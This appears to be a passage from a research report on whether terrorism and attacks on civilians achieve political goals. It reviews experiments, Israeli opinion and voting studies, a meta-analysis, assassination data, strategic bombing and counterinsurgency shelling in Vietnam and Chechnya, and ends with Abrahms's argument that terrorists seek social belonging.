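Even when researchers carefully match groups on size, goals and recent losses, the groups that turn to terrorism may still differ from the rest in some way that nobody recorded. Experiments avoid this problem by comparing people's reactions instead of comparing groups. A researcher can describe an invented group to two sets of people and change only whether it kills anyone. Researchers can also take a real group and compare people who happened to live near its attacks with people who didn't. Social scientists call this a natural experiment, because chance or some outside event, rather than the researcher, determines who is exposed to the attacks.

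Both designs keep the attacker the same, so its strength, discipline and goals can't explain a difference in the results. But researchers can't arrange for some governments to suffer attacks and others not, so they mostly measure what ordinary people think and how they vote. These measures are still useful because Abrahms's account of why terrorism fails depends on what people believe about the attackers.

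### The same demand, with and without killing

Abrahms tested that account in an experiment, "The Credibility Paradox" (2013). As Political Violence at a Glance's *Extreme Ideas and Extreme Tactics?* describes it, each participant read a short story about a group that had captured Americans. The group wanted some of its members released from prison and promised to lay down its weapons in return. The group left the hostages unharmed in one version and killed them in the other.

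According to the signaling argument in bargaining theory, the killings should have made the demand harder to refuse. Abrahms found evidence against this in a national sample of adults. People inferred extreme aims from extreme methods, even though the demand was the same in both versions. He concludes in his abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2013) reprinted in *Cognitive Biases About Violence as a Negotiating Tactic*, that bargaining theory overestimates "the political utility of violence."

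The two versions of the story differ only in whether the group kills its captives, so the experiment is the clearest evidence so far that the tactic itself causes some of the damage. But both versions start with a kidnapping, so they don't test whether the public reacts differently to attacks on civilians and attacks on soldiers. A third version, in which the group ambushes an army patrol, would show whether the public objects to the choice of victims or to any bloodshed.

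Killing the hostages also means the government can no longer get them back through a deal. Some readers may have turned against the group for that reason, or because they wanted to see the killers punished. And readers knew only what the story told them about the group, whereas most people in a long conflict formed their opinion of the enemy years earlier.

### Israelis who lived near attacks

Gould and Klor (2010), in *Does Terrorism Work?*, studied a real conflict and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used surveys of Jewish Israelis from before each of the six parliamentary elections between 1988 and 2006. Their main analysis covers about 6,100 people, none living in the West Bank or Gaza. The surveys asked whether Israel should give up territory to the Palestinians for peace. For each respondent, Gould and Klor recorded how many civilians per 1,000 residents terrorists had killed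 in the person's district in the previous twelve months.

Palestinian groups preferred to attack the largest cities, as well as towns near militant strongholds such as Jenin. Gould and Klor therefore compared each of 18 districts with itself at other elections and subtracted the change in the country as a whole. This tests whether opinion in Haifa, for example, moved more than opinion elsewhere when Haifa had an unusually bad year.

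This works only if the attackers weren't choosing districts where opinion was already shifting. Gould and Klor found no sign that they were, since local opinion at one election didn't predict deaths before the next. They also checked whether people with certain views were leaving dangerous areas, and found no clear relationship between deaths and changes in a district's population.

When Gould and Klor assumed that each additional death had the same effect, they found no effect on support for concessions. When they allowed the effect to change as deaths rose, support first went up and then came down. In a version of the analysis that starts in 1992, the estimated change in support is

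$$2.66\,T - 27.16\,T^2$$

where $T$ is the number of deaths per 1,000 residents. For a district of 500,000 people, this gives the following figures.

| Deaths in the past year | Change in support for concessions |
|---|---|
| 5 | +2.4 points |
| 10 | +4.2 points |
| 25 | +6.5 points |
| 40 | +3.9 points |
| 50 | −0.6 points |
| 55 | −3.6 points |

When all six surveys are included, the effect on support for concessions peaks at about 26 deaths and turns negative at about 52. Most districts never got near these numbers. Of the 102 combinations of district and election year, seven were past the peak, and only Jerusalem in 2003 had enough deaths for attacks to have reduced support overall. Gould and Klor estimate that attacks in the previous year made the median respondent in 2003 more likely to support concessions, by 4.2 percentage points. The effect was larger among groups that usually lean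 right, such as religious people and people with less schooling.

One of their explanations for the downturn resembles Abrahms's theory, except that people infer extreme goals only after many attacks. The two studies' findings might therefore be consistent for heavy violence but conflict for light violence. But the downturn is the less certain part of the curve, because only seven observations lie past the peak and six of them come from one year. It also comes at a far lower death toll than the 400 a month that Wood and Kathman reported for African insurgencies, so the two curves probably describe different processes.

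### What the local comparison leaves out

Gould and Klor subtracted the national change, which removed the effect of anything else happening in Israel, such as a peace process or a recession, but also any effect an attack had on the whole country. If a bombing in Haifa made Israelis in general ten points less willing to make concessions, but people in Haifa only six points less willing, they would have estimated that the bombing raised support for concessions by four points.

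Gould and Klor's national figures suggest that this could have happened.

| Election | Civilians killed in the year before | Would trade land for peace | Accept a Palestinian state | Call themselves right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 6 | 40% | 26% | 50% |
| 1992 | 11 | 50% | 29% | 43% |
| 1996 | 71 | 43% | 48% | 39% |
| 1999 | 2 | 50% | 55% | 39% |
| 2003 | 275 | 55% | 49% | 52% |
| 2006 | 19 | 57% | 67% | 41% |

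Between 1999 and 2003, during the second intifada, support for a Palestinian state fell by about seven points and the share of Israelis who called themselves right-wing rose by thirteen. Willingness to trade land went up, but the wording of that question had changed. The 1999 survey used a seven-point scale, and Gould and Klor counted the middle answer as a refusal. The 2003 survey had four options and no middle, which would push some undecided people into agreeing. (This doesn't affect their local comparison, because the wording was the same in every district.)

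By 2006 the violence had died down, and more Israelis accepted a Palestinian state than before the uprising. The attacks may have hardened opinion for a while and then worn people down, or they may have slowed an existing trend toward compromise. Six national surveys aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Voters who move right

Studies of votes give clearer evidence of a backlash. Berrebi and Klor (2008), in *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?*, found that an attack in a town within three months of an election raised the right bloc's share of the vote for the two main blocs there by 1.35 percentage points. That can matter in a country divided almost evenly between left and right. In a later summary on the website of SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, Klor says that deaths also changed votes outside the attacked town. This is another reason to think that comparing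 nearby and distant towns misses some of the public's reaction.

Rockets from Gaza provide a different natural experiment. Armed groups there have fired them at southern Israel since 2001, and their range has grown as the rockets have improved, so a town can come within range regardless of its voters' views. Getmansky and Zeitzoff (2014) compared towns inside and outside the range and found that the right-wing vote was 2 to 6 percentage points higher inside it.

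They attributed this to the threat of attack, but a later study found that being under threat without being hit made little difference. Elster (2019), in *Rockets and votes*, covered elections from 1999 to 2015 and used property damage claims to measure how badly rockets had hit each town. Each additional 1,000 claims raised the right's share by about 4 points. Both results could come from the same behavior, because the towns within range include the ones that rockets hit, and a large shift in those towns would raise the average even if the others hadn't changed. In either case, the rockets helped the parties that were traditionally least willing to give up land.

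Gould and Klor found the same shift in their own surveys, so different samples can't explain the conflict between votes and opinions. They argue that voters moved to right-wing parties as those parties became more willing to make concessions. Attacks make security more important to voters, who trust the right more on that issue. The right can then attract former left-wing voters, especially if it softens its position on territory. Likud, the main right-wing party, ruled out any division of the land in its 1988 platform. In 2005 a Likud-led government withdrew from Gaza, and by 2009 the party said it was prepared to make territorial concessions for a reliable peace.

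Whether this helps the attackers depends on how far each change goes. Write $p$ for the chance that the right wins the next election, $R$ for the share of the disputed land it would give up and $L$ for the share the left would give up. The attackers can expect

$$p\,R + (1-p)\,L$$

If the right and the left are equally likely to win, and the right offers the attackers 10 percent and the left 50 percent, the attackers can expect 30 percent. If attacks raise the right's chance of winning to 60 percent, the result depends on how much the right raises its offer. At 20 percent, the attackers' expected share rises to 32 percent. At 12 percent, it falls to about 27 percent. They break even if the right offers nearly 17 percent.

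Gould and Klor's evidence is weakest on how far terrorism moved the right. A party platform is national, so comparing districts can't show what changed it. Between 1988 and 2009 Israel also went through the Oslo peace process, large-scale immigration from the former Soviet Union and a long debate about whether a state that ruled millions of Palestinians could stay both Jewish and democratic. Any of these could have moved Likud.

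### Hostility across 326 studies

Israel may be unusual, so it helps to know how people react elsewhere. In the meta-analysis *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes*, Godefroidt (2022) averaged 1,733 estimates from 326 studies between 1985 and 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries. She expressed each result as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

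Terrorism had an average correlation of 0.126 with hostility toward outsiders, 0.131 with conservative attitudes and 0.090 with rallying around the nation and its leaders. These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.13 means that terrorism accounts for less than 2 percent of the differences in these attitudes between people. Godefroidt illustrates the size with a scale from 0 to 100 of how warmly someone feels about a group. Terrorism would move a person who was neutral about illegal immigrants from 50 to about 43.

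The size of the effect also depends on the method. The correlation between terrorism and hostility toward outsiders averaged 0.167 in studies that measured everything in a single survey, 0.090 in experiments, and 0.089 in natural experiments and studies that followed opinion over time. People who already dislike foreigners may worry more about terrorism, another selection problem that would make a survey overstate the effect. When Godefroidt looked only at exposure to particular attacks, not at fear or anger about terrorism, the correlation with hostility fell to 0.044, which she couldn't distinguish from zero.

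These results fit Abrahms's view better than Gould and Klor's, but they don't directly contradict Gould and Klor, because someone can become both more hostile and more willing to concede. After a bombing, an Israeli could hate Hamas more and also be more eager for Israel to leave Gaza. Few of the attitudes in the meta-analysis correspond to what a terrorist group demands, so the average doesn't show how often anger at the attackers prevents a concession.

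The attacker's identity matters too. The correlation with hostility toward outsiders was 0.121 for Islamist terrorism and 0.056 for other terrorism, and the second figure could be due to chance. Godefroidt suggests that people may react less to violence itself than to violence by a low-status outside group. If so, the same tactic would hurt some groups more than others for reasons unrelated to their strength. But only 2 percent of her estimates concern far-right violence, so the comparison is rough. Only seven of the studies took place outside Western countries and Israel, although countries such as Afghanistan, Iraq and Nigeria have suffered far more terrorism.

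Researchers have since mostly examined how far the best-known cases generalize. Godefroidt had already found that rallying was much stronger in studies of September 11 (a correlation of 0.224) than in other studies (0.061). Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust*, combined natural experiments on jihadist attacks and concluded that much of the European evidence for rallying came from outliers such as the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. An attack therefore may not make a government more popular or unite the country against the attackers.

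People in Western countries may also have got used to Islamist attacks and no longer react as they once did. *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?* examines this with more than 170 earlier studies and 800 estimates. An early version, *Islamist Terrorism Continues to Affect Political Attitudes* (Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez, 2022), found that people were still reacting. When attackers struck near London Bridge in 2017 and again in 2019, thousands of British voters a day were using an online tool that matched their opinions to political parties. After both attacks, voters who used the tool were more supportive of restrictive security policies than those who had used it just before.

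### Killing a ruler or just missing

One natural experiment measures political change rather than public opinion. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) examines assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004. According to *Kill Joy*, a Reason magazine article about the study, 59 of the 298 attempts killed the leader. Countries where someone tries to kill the leader are unusual, so comparing them with peaceful countries would be misleading. Jones and Olken instead compared successful attempts with failed ones, because luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In November 1939, for example, a bomb hidden in a Munich beer hall exploded thirteen minutes after Hitler had left.

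One study found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the year after an assassin killed an autocrat than in the year after an attempt failed. According to History News Network's *Harvard economist says assassinations have little effect in democracies*, killing an elected leader made little difference. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small conflicts.

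But most attempts fail, so the benefit of trying is much smaller than 13 points. If one attempt in five succeeds, as in the full sample, and a failed attempt changes nothing, the average attempt raises the chance of a move toward democracy by 2.6 points. But a ruler who survives may well crack down on his opponents. If a failed attempt reduced the chance of democracy by 2.6 points compared with no attempt, the average attempt would not change that chance at all. Comparing successful and failed attempts can't show whether failed attempts have this effect.

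Killing a ruler isn't terrorism in the sense used here. It changes politics by removing the person who makes the decisions, which would explain why it matters more in a dictatorship. Bombing a bus leaves the decision-makers in place, so it can only work by changing their minds. The assassins also may not have wanted democracy, so the 13 points measure what followed the killing, not whether the killers got their way. Jones and Olken's result is therefore evidence that political violence can have large effects, but not that attacking civilians wins concessions.

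### From opinions to concessions

A change in opinion matters to a terrorist group only if the government acts on it. Leaders can ignore the public, and an angry public can elect leaders who refuse to negotiate. Gould and Klor point to the withdrawal from Gaza as a case where policy followed opinion, but one withdrawal with many possible causes is weak evidence. Reactions may also fade before a government decides anything, since negotiations take months or years. In the meta-analysis, the correlation with hostility was 0.143 when researchers measured exposure and attitudes on the same day and 0.062 when at least a day passed between them.

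The Israeli studies also compare more terrorism with less, not terrorism with none. By 1988 most Israelis already had a view of the Palestinian groups, and there was a limit to how much another bombing could change it. If killing civilians does most of its harm to a group's cause the first time, studies of later attacks will miss that harm. Gould and Klor acknowledge that a peaceful strategy might have served the Palestinians better, and that the gains may not have justified the harm to them.

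Because these studies keep the attacker the same, they also can't show how the public would react to a different one. The Palestinian groups could hurt Israel but had no prospect of defeating its army. A public facing an enemy that might win could be more willing to make a deal, or it could fight harder because it had more to lose. A larger version of Abrahms's experiment could test this by describing the group as either weak or strong, and as either killing its hostages or sparing them. If killing reduced support for a deal equally for both groups, that would be good evidence that the tactic hurts strong groups as well as weak ones. If it reduced support only for a deal with the weak group, the public's reaction would depend on who used the tactic.

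## States that attacked civilians in war

The Israeli studies can't show how people respond to an attacker stronger than the Palestinian groups, but wars fought by states might. States have armies, money and a chain of command, and some have bombed cities or shelled villages to make an opponent give in. This report defines terrorism as the work of non-state groups, so these attacks don't count, but the idea behind them is much the same. If states also gain little by attacking civilians, the weakness of terrorist groups can't be the whole reason they fail, which favors the tactic explanation. If states usually succeed, the actor explanation looks better.

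Some of these states wanted another government to change its policy, as most terrorist groups do. Others were fighting rebels and wanted villagers to stop helping them, which is closer to what the African rebels Thomas studied did when they attacked the government's local supporters. The evidence is better for villages than for governments, because researchers can compare a village that was attacked with a similar one nearby.

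### Bombing cities and bombing armies

Bombers can reach a city without first defeating the army that defends it, so air campaigns are a natural place to look for governments that gave in because their civilians were suffering. *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (Horowitz and Reiter, 2001) examined every attempt to coerce a country through air power from 1917 to 1999. According to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013), it counted 19 successes in 53 cases, or 36 percent.

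That is about five times the rate Abrahms found for terrorist groups' objectives, but it also covers threats and attacks against armed forces, so it isn't the success rate of attacking civilians. Horowitz and Reiter therefore tested whether targets gave in more often when their military was vulnerable to bombing or when their civilians were. Military vulnerability raised the chance of success, but civilian vulnerability made no difference. Success was also less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership. That may partly explain why terrorist groups rarely win, since most groups on the State Department's list in 2005 wanted to replace a regime.

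In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) had already reached a similar conclusion from case histories. He separated punishment, which hurts civilians or the civilian economy until the government gives in, from denial, which wrecks the enemy's plan for taking or holding the disputed territory. In his 2022 restatement, *Hammer and Anvil*, he counts 40 cases and says that coercion succeeded most often through denial and rarely if ever through punishment. He thinks this is because governments in a serious war want victory more than they want to avoid pain. A government will therefore put up with heavy civilian losses while it still expects to win, but has a reason to stop once it expects to lose the territory anyway.

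Pape's best example compares American bombing of North Vietnam in two periods. From 1965 to 1968, the United States bombed military and industrial targets to make the North end the insurgency in the South, and failed. In 1972, a similar set of air campaigns helped bring the North to the negotiating table and halted its offensive operations for several years. The 1972 bombing killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, so harsher punishment can't explain the better result. Pape thinks it worked better because the North had switched from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, which air power and the South Vietnamese army could stop. But the United States was also demanding less by then. The agreement of January 1973 let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, so the North gave up much less than Washington had wanted in the 1960s.

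Pape allows that punishing civilians may have worked in one case in a century. NATO bombed Serbia in 1999, killing about 500 civilians, and Slobodan Milosevic gave up control of Kosovo. Pape argues that Milosevic mainly feared an invasion, since NATO had put over 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders. He quotes a Russian envoy who said after meeting Milosevic that NATO had a plan for a ground operation. But the envoy said this on June 8, five days after Milosevic accepted the peace terms, so it is weak evidence of what persuaded him.

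Japan's surrender in 1945 is the obvious objection. Pape argues that Japan's leaders gave up because the naval blockade and the Soviet attack in Manchuria had left them unable to defend the home islands, and historians still disagree about how much the atomic bombs mattered. Even if the bombs were decisive, no terrorist group has come close to causing that much destruction.

Critics found Pape's categories too mechanistic, according to War on the Rocks, a defense policy website. The categories overlap, since bombing a city's rail yards kills people who live nearby and also stops troop trains. Pape coded his own cases, so he had to decide which effect influenced the government when both were present.

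His comparison also has a selection problem. Governments usually attack the enemy's army if they can destroy it, and are more likely to turn to cities when they are fighting guerrillas or an army they can't reach, because they then have few useful military targets. Punishment may therefore have a bad record partly because states tend to use it against their hardest opponents. Horowitz and Reiter's statistical test reduces this worry because it compares how vulnerable the targets were as well as what the attackers chose to bomb, but with 53 cases it can't control for many other factors.

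### Why states turn on civilians

States' reasons for attacking civilians affect any comparison of who wins. Downes found in *Targeting Civilians in War* that states are more likely to attack civilians when the war is going badly, and also when they want to annex land and see the people living there as a threat. According to a review published by the Carnegie Council, his data cover wars between states from 1816 to 2003, and he counts both deliberate attacks on civilians and strategies that do not distinguish civilians from soldiers. His earlier article, *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, adds that governments in long wars of attrition attack civilians in the hope of saving lives on their own side.

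Attacks on civilians look less useful than they are because desperate states are more likely to make them. Suppose that 50 states are winning easily and have a 90 percent chance of victory, and 50 are stuck in long wars and have a 40 percent chance. Half of the stuck states start attacking civilians, which raises their chance to 50 percent, and none of the others do. The 25 attackers win half their wars, while the 75 states that spared civilians win 55, or 73 percent. The tactic appears to lower the chance of victory by 23 points, even though it raised the chance for every state that used it. Downes gives the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 as real examples of easy wars. He argues that the democracies in those wars had no need to target civilians on purpose because they quickly defeated much weaker opponents.

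Annexation has the opposite effect. An army that drives people off land it has just occupied is usually winning already, so the attacks accompany victory but don't cause it. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 is a related case. The Dutch army surrendered after the raid and a threat to bomb Utrecht, but German tanks had already reached Rotterdam, so punishing civilians may not fully explain the surrender.

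Annexation can also succeed without persuading anyone, because a state that empties a province doesn't need the inhabitants or their government to agree. Britain did something similar on a smaller scale in the Boer War, which it won after moving civilians into concentration camps to cut guerrillas off from food and information. Downes lists several such cases in which the winning side had victimized civilians. They are good evidence that attacking civilians can serve a military purpose, but they don't help much in understanding terrorist groups, which can rarely remove a population and mostly depend on someone else's decision.

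Successful threats also distort the record. A state that can credibly threaten to flatten a city may get what it wants without bombing it, so a list of attacks would contain mostly cases where threats failed. Horowitz and Reiter's definition covers threats, which should help, but private warnings and concessions made in anticipation are hard to find. The problem is smaller for terrorist groups, because hardly anyone gives in to a group that hasn't attacked yet.

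### Bombed villages in Vietnam

Wars against rebels allow closer comparisons, and they come with a clear theory of why violence against a whole village should fail. Write $p_1$ for a villager's chance of being killed if he helps the rebels and $p_0$ for his chance if he doesn't. Let $h$ be how bad that would be for him and $b$ the value he places on helping. The threat of violence keeps him from helping only if

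$$(p_1 - p_0)\,h > b$$

Suppose a villager gains a benefit $b$ of 5 from helping the rebels and suffers a harm $h$ of 100 if the state attacks him. If the police arrest and kill only known helpers, his chance of being harmed might be 10 percent if he helps ($p_1$) and 1 percent if he doesn't ($p_0$). Helping adds 9 to his expected harm, more than the benefit, so he stays out. If aircraft bomb the village, $p_1$ might be 6 percent and $p_0$ 5 percent. Staying neutral is now more dangerous than it was under the police, but helping adds only 1 to his expected harm, so he may as well help. The rebels may also warn or shelter their own people, which would make $p_1$ smaller than $p_0$ and give him a reason to join.

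In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) tested this using data on more than 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets from July to December 1969. American advisers rated how strongly the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, controlled each hamlet, and pilots reported where they had dropped their bombs. The researchers counted a hamlet as bombed if at least one air attack fell within two kilometers of its center. They compared what had happened by December to hamlets that had the same rating in July.

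| Control in July | Change by December | Bombed in September | Not bombed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly government | Slipped to contested or insurgent | 36% | 25% |
| Mostly insurgent | Improved to contested or government | 39% | 50% |
| Fully insurgent | Still fully insurgent | 74% | 51% |

The pattern favors the insurgents in every row. But the Air Force chose its targets, and it bombed hamlets fully under insurgent control about ten times as often as those fully under government control, so it may have bombed places the government was about to lose anyway.

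Kocher and colleagues tried to deal with this in two ways. They matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones of similar population, wealth, terrain, distance from the border and insurgent strength in the surrounding district. In the matched sample, bombing raised the chance that a fully insurgent hamlet stayed that way by about 13 percentage points. They also used each hamlet's ratings in July and August to predict its bombing in September, and checked whether the predicted bombing went with more insurgent control in December. That method is valid only if, once the September rating is held constant, the summer ratings were related to control in December only through the bombing. This is hard to believe, because a hamlet's loyalties have deep causes that a monthly rating captures badly.

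Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, make the same criticism and have a better solution, which they found in the arithmetic of the American military's own computer program. It worked as follows:

1. Advisers answered 169 questions about the security, politics and economy of each hamlet.
2. The program turned the answers into scores between 1 and 5 on 19 topics.
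3. It rounded each score to the nearest whole number, so 4.4999 became 4 and 4.5001 became 5.
4. It combined the rounded scores into one security grade from A to E, and planners saw only the grade.

Two hamlets with almost identical answers could therefore get different grades. Planners used the grades, along with other information, to assign air strikes, and hamlets just below a cutoff were bombed more than hamlets just above one. Dell and Querubin compared the two groups and found that they were similar before grading and showed no difference during a 1969 trial run, when the program calculated grades but did not distribute them. They also found no sign that commanders used the grades to decide where to send ground troops.

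Going from no bombing to the average amount made a village 27 percentage points more likely to have a local guerrilla squad, when 38 percent of villages had one on average. It also made the Viet Cong's political branch 25 points more likely to be active, attacks on local forces, officials or civilians 9 points more likely, and local governments 25 points less likely to collect taxes. Worse security also lowered a village's grade at the next rating, which led to more bombing.

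These estimates apply to hamlets near a cutoff, where the grade could change the decision to bomb. Planners with good intelligence about a valuable target would have bombed it whatever its grade, so the study mostly measures the effects of poorly informed bombing, the kind most likely to kill the wrong people.

Attacks on civilians can fail even when the victims understand the attacker's demand, because they may lack the power to meet it. Abrahms's theory is that such attacks backfire because victims misread the demand, but in Vietnam, American aircraft dropped leaflets that stated it outright. One showed a ruined village and warned that "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this." Some villagers may have doubted the warning, since leaflets drifted for kilometers and reached places that weren't targets. Others understood it but couldn't comply, because unarmed farmers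 had no way to throw out armed guerrillas. Terrorist groups face a similar problem when they attack people such as bus passengers, who don't make foreign policy.

### Shelled villages in Chechnya

Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, came to the opposite conclusion about Russian artillery in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. He studied 159 strikes on populated places, fired from two bases, that killed at least 265 people. The base at Shali fired 71 percent of the shelling under a doctrine called harassment and interdiction. Its gunners fired at random intervals on random days, without evidence of enemy movement, to make it dangerous for rebels to move. The rest came from Khankala and was largely due to drunk soldiers and accidents.

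Lyall treated this as close to random. The Russians hit 73 of the 147 settlements within range. He checked whether features such as population, poverty, altitude or the presence of a Russian garrison predicted which settlements they hit. The best predictor, altitude, scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. He then paired the village hit in each strike with a similar village that hadn't been hit, matching them on recent rebel attacks and Russian sweeps as well.

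The shelled villages averaged 2.11 rebel attacks in the 90 days before a strike and 1.50 in the 90 days after. The comparison villages went from 2.15 to 2.05 over the same periods. Subtracting one change from the other leaves a drop of about 0.51 attacks, or 24 percent, which Lyall attributes to the shelling. Strikes that killed or wounded people were followed by fewer attacks, which counts against the view that deaths drive people to join the rebels.

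A writer on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, doubted that harassment fire is random. Gunners told to disrupt movement presumably aim at the roads and woods they think rebels use. Matching on past attacks should remove most of the resulting bias, but it can't remove bias from anything the gunners knew and Lyall didn't.

Every comparison village was within range of the same guns, so its residents knew they could be next. If the shelling angered or frightened the whole region equally, subtracting the comparison villages would remove that effect, much as subtracting the national trend did in Gould and Klor's study of Israel. Lyall therefore estimates the effect of being hit when your neighbors might be, not the effect of a policy of shelling villages. Rebels could also have moved their attacks elsewhere, though Lyall thinks this was limited because most Chechen groups operated in their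 own village.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Comparison | Period after the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocher and colleagues | Similar hamlets, bombed or not | 3 months | More insurgent control |
| Dell and Querubin | Hamlets just below or above a rounding cutoff | Next quarter up to the US withdrawal | More guerrillas, more attacks, weaker local government |
| Lyall | Similar villages in artillery range, shelled or not | 90 days | 24 percent fewer attacks |

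Kocher and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Rebels who fully control a village have no need to attack anyone there, so a fall in attacks could mean that they are winning. That is true in principle, but it can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because Dell and Querubin found that attacks and rebel control both rose. The explanation also fits badly with the war in Chechnya, where the number of active rebels fell from more than 10,000 to fewer than 1,000 by 2005.

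Their other suggestion is more persuasive. Chechen rebels fought in groups of ten to twenty-five, mostly near home, and relied on people who knew them. A village that had suffered for their attacks could press them to stop. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from North Vietnam, so a local squad that gave in to its neighbors would have had to answer to its superiors. In the invented example above, a villager acting alone barely changes his risk by refusing to help. If the whole village could make the rebels leave, everyone's risk might fall from 5 or 6 percent to 1 percent, which would give them a strong incentive to act.

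Timing may matter too. Siroky and a coauthor point out in *Random or Retributive?* that earlier research found fewer attacks in the places that were hit and in the short term, which doesn't show that the violence was effective. Ninety days is a short time to plan revenge, and a relative of someone killed in one village could take revenge in another. Lyall sensibly chose that window because other events would blur a longer comparison, but his study would miss slow retaliation.

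The amount of force probably matters too. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace, Part II* describes a study by Yuri Zhukov of violence in Chechnya from 2000 to 2012, which found that a government does worst when it uses some repression but not enough. At that level, rebels can still fight back, and the population has turned against the state. Russia had nearly 80,000 soldiers in an area the size of New Jersey, so it could follow up its shelling with ground troops, which the Americans often couldn't do. This makes it hard to tell what the shelling alone achieved.

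Dell and Querubin's study has the strongest design of the three, and its result agrees with that of Kocher and colleagues. The Chechen study is best read as evidence of an exception, in which a local, isolated rebellion faced an occupier that could stay. This exception is of little relevance to a terrorist group, which faces a stronger opponent and can't occupy territory.

### How far states can stand in for terrorist groups

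States don't have some of the handicaps that, under the actor explanation, make terrorism fail. Everyone knew who was bombing Hanoi and what it wanted. An air force also stops when its government orders it to, and Washington paused the bombing several times to encourage talks. In terms of the earlier inequality for concessions, a state can threaten far more harm than a terrorist group, and its target has much better reason to believe that a deal would end the attacks. If terrorism failed only because the groups using it were weak and poorly disciplined, punishment by states should work fairly often. It doesn't, according to Pape's reading and Horowitz and Reiter's figures, which counts in favor of the tactic explanation.

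Evidence from states that attacked civilians in war counts for less than it might, because states tend to demand more than terrorist groups do. North Vietnam was fighting to unify the country, and its leaders would have refused to give that up under almost any bombing. A terrorist group that wants a few prisoners released is asking for much less. A strong attacker with a small demand might do better than either kind of attacker, but there are few examples among states fighting major wars.

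Civilians' reactions also depend on who attacks them. Dell and Querubin cite research in Afghanistan, where people harmed by American-backed forces became more supportive of the Taliban, while people harmed by the Taliban did not move toward the government to the same extent. In Vietnam, the American forces were foreign, and many Vietnamese saw the United States as the successor to French colonial rule. People may tolerate violence from a homegrown rebel group that they wouldn't forgive from an occupier. A group that attacks a foreign public, as al-Qaida did, is in roughly the same position as a foreign army but lacks its military strength.

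Testing the predictions in the table requires comparing strong actors that attack civilians with equally strong ones that don't, and Vietnam comes close to providing that comparison. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between a US Marine region and a US Army region. The Army relied on overwhelming firepower and large raids. The Marines placed small units in villages, worked with local police and built schools and clinics. Hamlets just inside the Marine region suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks and were less likely to have insurgents present, and people there thought better of both the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. The hamlets on either side of the boundary had been similar beforehand, including in the number of attacks.

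The Army and the Marines belonged to the same state and fought the same enemy, so strength can't explain the gap, although other differences between them may have contributed. Since the Marines fought too, the comparison is between more firepower and less. Dell and Querubin note that it doesn't show whether either approach did better than staying out of the war.

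## The argument that terrorists want social belonging

In *What Terrorists Really Want*, published in *International Security*, Abrahms (2008) doubted that most terrorists are trying to win. He argued that people join terrorist groups mainly to form close ties with the other members, and that the groups then do what keeps them together, even when it hurts the cause they claim to fight for.

Abrahms's argument is a version of the actor explanation, but it doesn't depend on the groups being weak. A weak group tries to change a government's policy and fails, whereas a circle of friends that needs a cause to hold it together may hardly be trying. If so, its failures are poor evidence of how well terrorism works for groups that are trying. Abrahms thinks terrorist groups have little coherence, meaning that their actions don't consistently serve the same goals, at least if their goals are the ones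 in their platforms.

### Seven habits that look self-defeating

Abrahms began with what anyone who holds the strategic model has to assume:

1. Terrorists have fairly stable and consistent political goals, which their organization's platform states.
2. They weigh the likely political results of at least their most obvious options.
3. They choose terrorism when they expect better political results from it than from the alternatives.

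He then described seven habits that he thought contradicted these assumptions, drawing on the records of dozens of groups since the late 1960s. He also argued that each habit helps a group survive.

| Habit | One of his examples | How it helps the group survive |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tactic that doesn't win concessions | None of 28 well-known groups won its demands by attacking civilians | Governments harden, so the struggle goes on |
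| Taking up terrorism early and seldom becoming a peaceful party | Italian groups used violence from the start of the protests of the late 1960s, when they could have protested legally | Members don't drift off into ordinary politics |
| Refusing compromise | The al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades, a Palestinian group, answered Israel's January 2001 offer of Gaza and most of the West Bank with a wave of attacks | No settlement makes the group unnecessary |
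| Changing aims | Action Directe in France moved between Israel, nuclear energy and the Catholic Church | No government can satisfy every demand |
| Leaving attacks unclaimed | Unknown attackers carried out 64 percent of attacks from 1968 on | The group avoids reprisals |
| Fighting groups with the same aims | The Tamil Tigers wiped out other Tamil groups in the mid-1980s | Rivals can't take its recruits |
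| Carrying on after failure, or after the grievance has gone | The Red Army Faction took up the Palestinian cause when the Vietnam War ended | The members stay together |

Economists often work out what people want from the trade-offs they make, and Abrahms did the same with groups. If a group keeps giving up political gains to survive, he reasoned, its members must value the group more than the gains. He didn't think they were irrational. Wanting friends is as rational as wanting a state, and psychiatric studies mostly find that terrorists are normal people.

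Several of the seven habits could also serve a political purpose, though. People who want to govern a country have good reason to get rid of their competitors before the old regime falls. Killing rivals looks self-defeating if the only aim is a Tamil homeland, but it left the Tigers as the dominant Tamil force. Abrahms also cites the Algerian war of independence, in which the FLN and a rival nationalist movement at first attacked each other more than they attacked the French. The FLN defeated its rival, negotiated independence in 1962 and then ruled Algeria as the only legal party until 1989.

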